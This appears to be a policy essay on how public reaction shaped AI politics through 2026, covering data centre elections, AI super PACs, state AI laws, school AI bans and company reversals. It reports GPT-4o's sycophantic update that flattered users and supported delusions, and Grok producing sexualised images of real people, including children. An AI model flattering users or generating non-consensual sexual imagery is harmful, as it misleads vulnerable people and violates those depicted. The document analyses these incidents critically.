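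In a survey that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot tested the effect of question wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said "a lot" or "some". Many people apparently say an issue influenced their vote when the question assumes that it did.

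Polls before the election had also ranked AI low among voters' concerns. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue in an open-ended question, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. They point out that hardly anyone would have chosen AI at the previous election, and that a small group of voters who care intensely about an issue can decide a close race. If 1% of voters chose their candidate because of AI and split 80 to 20, they would add 0.6 points to their preferred candidate's margin, which would matter only in the closest contests.

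Most Democratic gains have simpler explanations than opposition to data centres. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) argues that the revolt mattered, but it also lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic win. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted Republican.

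Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were AI boosters. This is weak evidence that supporting AI hurt them unless Republicans who kept their seats were much less likely to be boosters, and the article doesn't make that comparison. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue did matter, but acknowledges that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than other Democrats. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to attack. Campaigns in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try the message.

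Politicians behaved as if the issue mattered. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in the messages it recommended for almost half of the battleground races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard lines on data centres. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who lost, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who won, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. Politicians can change position because they expect a public backlash, just as the chemical firms cut pollution before the public had seen their figures, so the effect of opinion may be larger than election results show.

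### Campaign spending and Alex Bores

Estimates of how much groups concerned with AI policy spent on the congressional elections range from $72 million to $79 million. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated the spending. Leading the Future, backed by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports light national rules that override state laws. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

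In these elections, parts of the AI industry opposed each other as well as the public. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending at $44.4 million by groups favouring stricter rules and $27.9 million by groups favouring lighter rules. If candidates who favoured stricter rules did well, their supporters' larger budgets are one possible reason.

The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

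Bores's defeat is weak evidence that industry money punished a legislator for regulating AI. He had almost twice as much outside AI money behind him as against him, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted stricter rules could choose either man. The defeat does show that leading on the issue did not guarantee higher office, even with $15 million of support. It might still discourage other state legislators, who could notice the attack adverts more than Lasher's policies.

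The industry networks became cautious afterwards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign finance specialists told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. Its largest effort was in South Carolina, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

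Public First's record is a better test of whether a pro-safety position won votes, because the group supported candidates of both parties. Gage lists four Democrats it backed who won and four Republicans it backed who lost. One other Republican, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won. If supporting AI safety had been a major advantage, it should have helped the Republicans too. The results fit the national swing to the Democrats much better.

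Two groups that attacked candidates close to the AI industry claimed that all 11 of their targets lost. Both targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so the total is ten people. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats, so the national swing may explain their losses. It cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, but one race is weak evidence that the attacks worked.

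### AI risk, bills, jobs or dislike of companies

Even where AI influenced votes, voters may not have understood or feared the risks of AI models. They may have objected to higher electricity bills, to losing their jobs or to large companies getting their way. The table lists what one would expect to see under each explanation.

| Main motive | Local votes | Elections to Congress | Reasons people give |
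|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of AI risk | Opposition to data centres wherever they are | Gains for supporters of safety rules in both parties | Harm from AI |
| Electricity bills | Strongest opposition close to home, or where bills have risen most | Gains for the party that voters trust on prices | Cost of power |
| Fear for jobs | Mixed, since building work creates jobs | Gains where many workers are exposed to AI | Job losses |
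| Dislike of large companies | Opposition even to projects that would cost residents little | Losses for candidates with industry money | Company power, and politicians who don't listen |

Higher electricity bills were the most common main worry about data centres in TrueDot's survey, named by 23%, compared with 15% for harms from AI, 15% for strain on the power grid and 13% for water use. OpenAI might prefer voters to be angry about bills rather than its product, but independent polling also shows that bills matter. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill.

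Voters also oppose data centres more when they are closer to home. Lundry describes a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Noise, water use and power lines can explain that rise, but fear that a model might escape its developer's control cannot, because such a model is as dangerous in Ohio as in New Jersey.

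Survey respondents answering in their own words also described local effects. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, reports that 28% of respondents to their August survey mentioned environmental damage and 15% mentioned quality of life.

Bills alone don't explain the Wilmington vote. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, yet about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings. They may have wanted to prevent a later project, or to rebuke the council. Among TrueDot's respondents, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% said the same of the buildings themselves. After the election, Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and people put AI companies and data centres alongside health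 insurers and drug companies. That suggests a general distrust of powerful companies that now extends to AI firms.

There is less evidence on jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a Newsweek event that young union members in Michigan feared for careers they were just beginning. In focus groups held by Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. They were complaining about how few jobs the buildings bring, and perhaps also about the jobs that AI will take.

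Fear of AI could still have added to the other motives. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the same event that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the data centres. Someone worried about her bills may find it easier to vote against a data centre if she also distrusts AI. But none of these polls tested what voters knew about AI, so they cannot show that understanding it changed any votes.

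### The ban on state AI laws

American legislation on AI shows in more detail how public concern becomes law, or fails to. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Few voters could have known about the clause, because the bill was mostly about tax and spending. Culpepper would expect companies to win under these conditions.

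The ban's supporters lost because other organised groups noticed it and objected. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress against it. Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers, and child safety groups and musicians feared losing legal protections. Senator Marsha Blackburn was a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law against cloning singers' voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with exemptions, then abandoned it after campaigners said the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

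Many of the senators who voted against the ban had seemed ready to accept some form of it days earlier, so the near-unanimous vote is weak evidence of overwhelming public pressure. Public opinion probably helped by making it risky to be one of the few senators who voted for the ban at the end, but state officials and campaigners were mainly responsible for its defeat. Their victory was partial, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which did not need a vote in Congress.

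### How two state laws became weaker

In California and New York, public concern got AI legislation onto the agenda and organised interests shaped its text. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophes and keep a way to shut them down, and would have made developers legally liable for severe harm. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

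A year later he signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. It left out most of the duties that companies had fought over in SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the new bill.

Polls show no large rise in public concern between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that concern did not decide the outcome. The law's cost to developers changed more. In the meantime, Newsom had asked academics for advice, and their report recommended greater transparency. The comparison is imperfect because the advice, company support and another year of AI news coincided.

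New York followed a similar course. Bores and the state senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies avoided the terms they most disliked, and legislators got a law to present to worried voters, few of whom will compare it with the original version.

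### A scandal in South Korea

Public alarm can produce a strict law quickly. In August 2024, South Korean journalists reported that people were using AI to turn ordinary photographs of women and schoolgirls into fake sexual images, then trading them on the messaging app Telegram. Many of the people making them were teenagers. Women protested in Seoul, and the president called for a crackdown.

On 26 September the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such images, with up to three years in prison. A 2020 law had punished people who made and distributed them, but not people who only watched them. The technology and the harm already existed, and legislators could have banned viewing in 2020. The main change in the weeks before the vote was the public reaction, so this is a stronger case of public influence than any of the American ones.

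The law's scope was narrow, though. Everyone could understand the harm, the victims were identifiable, no large company wanted to defend the images, and the political parties agreed. The law mainly targets people who misuse AI and imposes few obligations on those who build it. Three months later, after years of drafts, the same assembly passed a general law on AI while the country was preoccupied with the president's impeachment, which shows that governments can also regulate AI with little public attention.

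### After the autumn of 2026

President Trump's language on AI changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. By 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

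Voters' growing attention to AI may have caused the softer language, since the share who ranked it among their top priorities had tripled over the previous year. But the break-ins by AI agents at real organisations, or advice from security officials, could have had the same effect without pressure from voters. His November remark about regulation suggests that his policy changed less than his tone.

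Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the new task force used its first meeting to commission a study of the risks of AI in cybersecurity and biology and of losing control of models. It also told Emil Michael, a senior official, to set up an incident reporting system. Neither step requires developers to change anything. In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and the lawsuit could force changes if they win. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had featured his own lawsuit against the company in his campaign adverts, which suggests he thought it would win votes.

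*AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes discussions of AI at the United Nations and during Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September. Such discussions do not impose duties on anyone.

Congress could do much more, but as of early December it had only promised to. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, said before the election that his party would summon the heads of AI companies to hearings if it won the House. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide over AI policy, because its winning candidates varied widely and had little consensus. Any law would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

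The firmest results so far are the local bans on data centres, now in force in Ohio towns that voted for them, including Granville and Piqua. Technology shares fell after the election because investors expected companies to build data centres more slowly. Some of the new governors could go further. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, promised to halt approvals of new data centres. Like the local bans, that would affect where and how fast companies can run AI models, but it would not regulate the models' safety.

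## What companies and schools changed after public reaction

Companies and school systems can change how people use AI without waiting for new laws. Since 2025, several have withdrawn or restricted AI products within days or months of public complaints. Lawsuits, regulators and commercial interests often pushed them toward the same changes, so the complaints weren't necessarily the cause.

### OpenAI's flattering update

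On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised almost any idea and sometimes supported delusions. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected people to notice little difference, but users noticed almost immediately. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), AI experts and former executives complained too. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

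According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off before the update was released. OpenAI went ahead because it had no release test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. It reversed the release after three days of public use. The speed of the reversal is fairly good evidence that public reaction mattered, since no court or regulator could have acted so quickly. However, OpenAI was also monitoring the model's behaviour itself and might have withdrawn the update without any outcry.

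Users had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had started training the model on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes this weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People may enjoy a flattering answer to their own question but feel alarmed by a screenshot of a chatbot encouraging someone else's delusion.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials went well.

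Users pushed the other way after OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many objected, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company soon made GPT-5 warmer.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o mainly to simplify ChatGPT, so bringing it back did not reverse a safety decision. The restored version was also different from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. But users wanted the warmth that made the model easy to grow attached to, and OpenAI had listed emotional over-reliance among its concerns about the April update. The protest probably succeeded because the users were paying customers. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite new protests, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose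 it each day.

### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. The public had known about the dangers since October 2024, when the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company and the case received wide press coverage.

When Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for teenagers, it faced several lawsuits and pressure from regulators, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*. The day before, a group of US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Parents' alarm had not been enough to end the chats in the first year, and over that year it was mainly the company's legal risk that grew. Press coverage may still have mattered indirectly, by leading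 more families to sue and more politicians to take an interest.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban but that others questioned how the company would check users' ages. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers who had to give up an AI companion too quickly might harm themselves. A company that responds to public anger with a deadline may leave little time to prepare for such effects.

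### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image editing to its Grok chatbot. Grok replies publicly on Musk's social network, X, so a user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and anyone could see the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people, including children, in the following weeks.

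X first responded officially on 3 January 2026, after nearly a week of criticism. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), X blamed the users who had requested the images and announced no change to Grok. On 9 January, Nolan (2026) reported that xAI had limited the image tools to paying subscribers, although Quartz noted that other users could still edit images on X. Later that month, X stopped the public Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images, but only in places where they were illegal, according to its statement as quoted by DW.

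By then, California's attorney general was investigating xAI, and several countries had blocked Grok or opened investigations, as LexisNexis reports. The European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. The company blamed users when it faced mostly criticism, and later tied part of its block to local law, which suggests that legal risk influenced it more than outrage did. But the outrage came before most of the investigations and probably helped start them.

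X's limits on sexualized images from Grok seem to have worked better in public than in private. After X announced them, nine reporters tested the chatbot in mid and late January for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). It still produced sexualized images, even when the reporters warned that the people shown did not consent. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* adds that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many.

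Grok's public account had not completely stopped generating sexualised images of real people, though. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They analysed 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely to contain sexualised images of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person shown, so they may have consented.

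Fontana and colleagues have no equivalent count from before the limits, so we cannot tell from their figures how much the limits helped. The figures do show that users had many ways of getting such images. X's statement had mentioned bikinis and underwear, but only 5.2% of the confirmed conversations involved a request for swimwear. Users more often asked for bunny suits, unbuttoned shirts or transparent fabric. X may have blocked the requests that newspapers had described and missed similar ones, though users may also have preferred other outfits from the start.

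A few people were responsible for many of the images. Nine of the 839 users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 conversations, so X could have prevented many cases by suspending their accounts, at least until they opened new ones.

### The European ban on "nudification" apps

European lawmakers then banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that they added the ban to the EU's AI Act through an amendment that took effect on 27 July. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

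The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment, published in November 2025 before the Grok scandal, did not include this ban. Lawmakers added it after the scandal, which is good evidence that public alarm contributed to this strict rule on one visible harm. The same amendment delayed broader safeguards by postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

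It is too early to tell how well the ban works. Fontana and colleagues cite Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), who studied three forums where people make such images and found that a new American law had not suppressed the activity.

### New York City

New York's school system, the largest in the United States, published draft guidance on AI on 24 March 2026. The guidance rated the risk of each use with a traffic light and gave most student use a yellow light, which left the decision to teachers. By 8 May the city had received more than 6,000 comments, 48% from educators and 42% from parents, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). More than 3,000 people signed a petition for a two-year moratorium. In late May Chancellor Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

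On 2 September New York City announced a one-year ban on generative AI for students from nursery classes through eighth grade (about age 14). The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the total, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Teachers can still use AI for planning lessons. Up to 50,000 high school students can use five approved products under supervision. The city also decided to drop more than 38 products already in its schools or switch off their AI features.

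The evidence that public reaction caused the change is stronger here than in the company cases. A change of leadership does not explain why the policy became stricter between March and September, because although Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani were both new in 2026, Samuels had also published the permissive draft. At the announcement, a city council member told campaigners, "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened." Samuels's admission in May is better evidence, because it was embarrassing to make, while politicians like to credit voters. Other influences included the city council, where more than half the members supported a moratorium, and a national teachers' union leader who called in May for a ban on student AI in elementary schools.

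The campaigners won a ban half as long as they wanted, and it did not cover high schools. Samuels said he had expected families to be afraid of AI but found that they were angry and distrusted institutions and education technology companies. He did not suggest that they had learned more about how AI works. The city's AI literacy teaching for high school students consists of only two 45-minute modules a year, and in trials, short lessons have seldom improved how people rely on AI.

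### Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, the second-largest US school district, parents campaigned mainly about screens and formed a group called Schools Beyond Screens in 2025. The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026) reports that parents complained of children playing video games in class, and of an AI app that made sexualised images when fourth graders used it for portraits of Pippi Longstocking. In June 2026 the school board voted unanimously to limit screen time, but it set no rules on AI and created a committee to recommend some.

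At that committee's first meeting, on 2 September, senior administrators revealed they had already banned generative AI for all students on the district's devices. Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that the news surprised board members and parents who had come to ask for a moratorium. The administrators said they had acted in the spirit of the screen-time vote, so the campaign about screens probably mattered more than any demand about AI. A change of leadership may also have helped. According to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*, the previous superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, had dismissed the parents' concerns as "newly informed privilege".

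These bans may not last. Both districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022 but were moving towards allowing AI by August 2023. In *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) expects organised opposition to any reversal this time.

The bans are also hard to enforce, because companies have built generative AI into translation apps, presentation software and search engines. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), a New York campaigner argues that such bans push companies to remove the worst features from their products.

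On 3 November Google announced that it would turn off its Gemini AI tools for school students unless administrators turned them on. It had opened its classroom version of Gemini to students of all ages only in August. But *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reports that schools that keep the AI tools off will also lose Google Search from next year. The new default is the one cautious parents would want, but losing Search makes it harder for schools to keep. The Los Angeles district has since disabled AI summaries in Google searches on its devices, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026).

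### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

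Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, but public criticism could still have influenced it. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety had published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and by its count more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The company may have wanted to answer its critics or avoid regulation, or its managers may have thought the safety work needed more time. The criticism preceded the delay, but Amodei did not say it influenced him, so this is much weaker evidence of public influence than the New York case.

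The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to Amodei's essay that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### The cases nobody hears about

Every case above became news, and the companies and schools involved all changed something. Such cases are therefore weak evidence of how often public complaints succeed. They leave out companies that ignored complaints until the press lost interest, and harms that no journalist reported. They also leave out products that a company quietly fixed or never released because it feared an outcry, and this omission would make public influence look smaller than it is.

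Fontana and colleagues describe an audit by Qiwei and colleagues (2024) of how X treats complaints that attract no publicity. Reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while reports that cited copyright led to fast ones. X evidently could remove images quickly. Copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to do so, which a victim's complaint did not at the time.

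To measure how often companies respond to public reaction, researchers would need to compile a list of incidents without knowing how each one ended. They could draw it from a public catalogue such as the AI Incident Database. For each incident, they would record when press coverage, lawsuits and investigations began, and whether the product changed within, say, six months. They could then compare incidents that caused similar harm but received different amounts of attention. This method would still miss harms that nobody reported.

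### Which decisions respond

The table compares how long each change took, and what else might explain it.

| Change | Who complained | Time to the change | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update | Users and AI experts | 3 days after release | OpenAI's own monitoring |
| OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o | Users | About 1 day after removal | Fear of losing subscribers |
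| Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors | Parents | 1 year after a widely reported lawsuit | Lawsuits and regulators |
| X limited Grok's image editing | The public and campaigners | 2 to 3 weeks after criticism began | Regulators |
| New York restricted student AI | Parents and teachers | 5 months after the draft | Pressure from politicians and a union |
| Los Angeles banned student AI | Parents | Roughly a year after parents organised | Change of superintendent |

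OpenAI responded within days to users who could leave. Parents, and women whose photographs strangers had altered, had less commercial power and waited weeks or months until regulators, courts or local politicians became involved. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and some changes were easier to make than others. OpenAI could restore an old model overnight, while a school system had to review dozens of products.

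All six changes concerned something outsiders could see, such as a chatbot's tone, an image or an app on a child's laptop. Four concerned children or sexual images. Most people can judge these harms without knowing how AI works. The changes left the companies free to keep developing more capable models.

Public reaction seems to have much less effect on how companies train models, use them internally and test them before release. The main exception is OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy, which followed complaints about a flaw that users could see. Users cannot see a training run or a model that only a company's staff use, so they cannot complain about problems there unless the company or an insider discloses them.

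## The argument that literacy moves responsibility away from developers

When the Grok chatbot edited photographs of women to undress them, X's first official response blamed the users who had asked for the images. Some critics think that teaching the public about AI can also shift responsibility from companies to users, because it trains people to cope with products that companies should have fixed.

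1. Many harms from AI follow from choices that developers and deployers make when they design and release products.
2. Literacy programmes present these harms as mistakes that users should learn to avoid.
3. The blame for the harms, the cost of preventing them and the effort to bring about reform therefore move to users.
4. Developers come under less pressure and change their products less.

All four steps are factual claims, though the first also involves judgement, because most harms have several causes. To conclude that the shift is wrong, critics must also claim that fairness requires whoever designs a product, profits from it and can most easily make it safer to bear the burden. Either the factual or the moral claims can be true without the other. A hospital that disciplines a nurse for following a faulty AI recommendation may treat her unfairly even if the developer then fixes the fault.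 And if training users made developers careless, more people would get hurt, regardless of who deserved the blame.

### Where the argument comes from

Two behavioural scientists, Chater and Loewenstein (2023), make the general version of this argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. They distinguish individual-level remedies, such as training and warnings, which help people do better within an existing system, from system-level remedies, which change the system through product design, law or liability. Both had worked mostly on individual-level remedies and now think their field expected too much of them. They cite an analysis of 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", which test small changes in how governments present choices and information. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. The phishing training at UC San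 Diego Health had a similarly small effect.

Chater and Loewenstein worry more that individual-level remedies draw support away from system-level ones, and that companies promote the individual-level ones for that reason. In the early 2000s the oil company BP advertised the idea of a personal "carbon footprint", and nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. They argue that this made climate change look like a problem of household habits, although large cuts in emissions would need carbon taxes and new energy systems. They do not reject individual-level remedies, and point out that countries have fought smoking with both gruesome labels and taxes.

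The closest precedent for AI literacy is financial literacy. Chater and Loewenstein draw on Lauren Willis, a law professor who argued in 2008 that American regulators had let companies sell almost any financial product as long as they disclosed its terms. When the products became too complex for buyers to understand, policymakers turned to teaching the buyers. She thought the teaching did little good and that, when people got into trouble, the approach "blames them for their plight" and deflects calls for regulation. Releasing a chatbot with a disclaimer and offering users a course on how to check its answers would fit the same pattern.

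Another source is the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 work on the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only whether the system had told it to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

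Training could make this worse, because a doctor who has taken a course on AI seems more at fault for missing an error than one who has not. But the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when some of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. It is hard to justify blaming people for mistakes their training did not enable them to avoid.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, apply the argument to AI companies. They say ChatGPT's disclaimer, which tells people to check important information, leaves users to verify answers from a product designed to sound confident. They also criticise Character.AI for reminding users that its characters are not real people when it could have changed the design. They accept that some users, such as lawyers, have a professional duty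 to check. But they think stories about individual responsibility compete with stories about systemic responsibility for limited public attention, and their evidence for this comes from research on climate change.

### Whether literacy programmes blame users

Design clearly contributes to some harms. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, which made it flatter people, and no AI literacy course could have reversed that. Other harms have more mixed causes. A developer can make its voice-cloning tool harder to abuse, but criminals were impersonating relatives on the phone before such tools existed.

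The main evidence on what literacy programmes teach comes from Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*. They read four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission and OECD jointly. All four concentrated on operating AI tools, evaluating their output and using them responsibly, and none dealt substantially with how people can take part in governing AI. Lund and Teel conclude that the frameworks train careful consumers of AI who have no say in how companies build it.

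Lund and Teel acknowledge that the frameworks differ. Penn State's covers equity, labour and democracy, and the European one is meant to make learners "ethical stewards" of AI. Lund and Teel chose the four frameworks as illustrations, so their findings do not show how common the omission is.

Literacy programmes can also leave out governance without blaming users, just as a driving course that never mentions car safety law does not teach learners that brake failures are their fault. In the Estonian lesson on ChatGPT, pupils learned that the system makes mistakes and that they should check its answers. This gave them the work of checking but still treated the mistakes as the product's fault. There is good evidence that literacy programmes teach users to do more to prevent harm, but much less evidence that they blame users for it.

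### Who writes and pays for literacy programmes

Lund and Teel think the omission of governance reflects the interests of the institutions that write AI literacy curricula, which they say are typically the ones that build AI. But governments, a university and international bodies published their four examples. If public bodies leave out governance too, industry authorship can't be the whole explanation. Schools may avoid the subject because it seems political, or because it is easier to test whether a pupil can spot an invented citation than whether she can take part in a public consultation.

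AI companies pay for some AI literacy teaching. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced an academy to train about 400,000 teachers over five years, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Company money can also reach public frameworks indirectly. Code.org, a non-profit that has received large donations from technology companies including Microsoft and Amazon, helped develop the AI literacy framework from the European Commission and the OECD.

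These companies have a reason to pay, because teachers who are comfortable with AI may bring it into their classrooms. They may gain less if the lessons explain how AI works, since Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were generally less willing to use it. The companies therefore have a reason to prefer lessons on writing prompts to lessons on how models fail.

Funding alone does not show what a company wants from lawmakers. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and Anthropic endorsed its successor, SB 53, but both funded the academy. Researchers could test whether the money affects teaching by asking reviewers to compare company-funded and independent curricula, without telling them who funded each one, and to record which ones cover regulation, complaints and liability.

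### Whether one remedy weakens support for another

The argument depends most on whether individual-level remedies "crowd out" system-level ones by reducing support for them. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran the best-known experiments on this question. They write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that they decided to look for evidence of crowding out because the economist Richard Thaler had pointed out a lack of it.

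In the first of six experiments, 201 people read about a carbon tax and a "nudge", a small change that leaves people free to choose. The nudge would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. When people could only accept or reject the tax, 70% introduced it. When they could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, 55% included the tax. Offering the easier remedy made the tax less popular, even though people could choose both.

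A later experiment ruled out the explanation that people were simply reluctant to choose two policies. Adding the energy nudge reduced support for a carbon tax from 45% to 26%, but adding a nudge about pensions made no difference. The results were similar among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Of the graduates who considered the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those who considered the energy nudge first.

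The last experiment suggested why the nudge might reduce support for the tax and how to prevent this. Support for the tax was 70% when the tax came first and 60% when the nudge came first, a difference that could be due to chance. When people first read that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, support for the tax was 72%, and they liked the nudge about as much as before. The researchers think nudges give people false hope of solving a problem without paying for it. If so, an AI course that told people how little they can do on their own would be less likely to reduce support for regulation.

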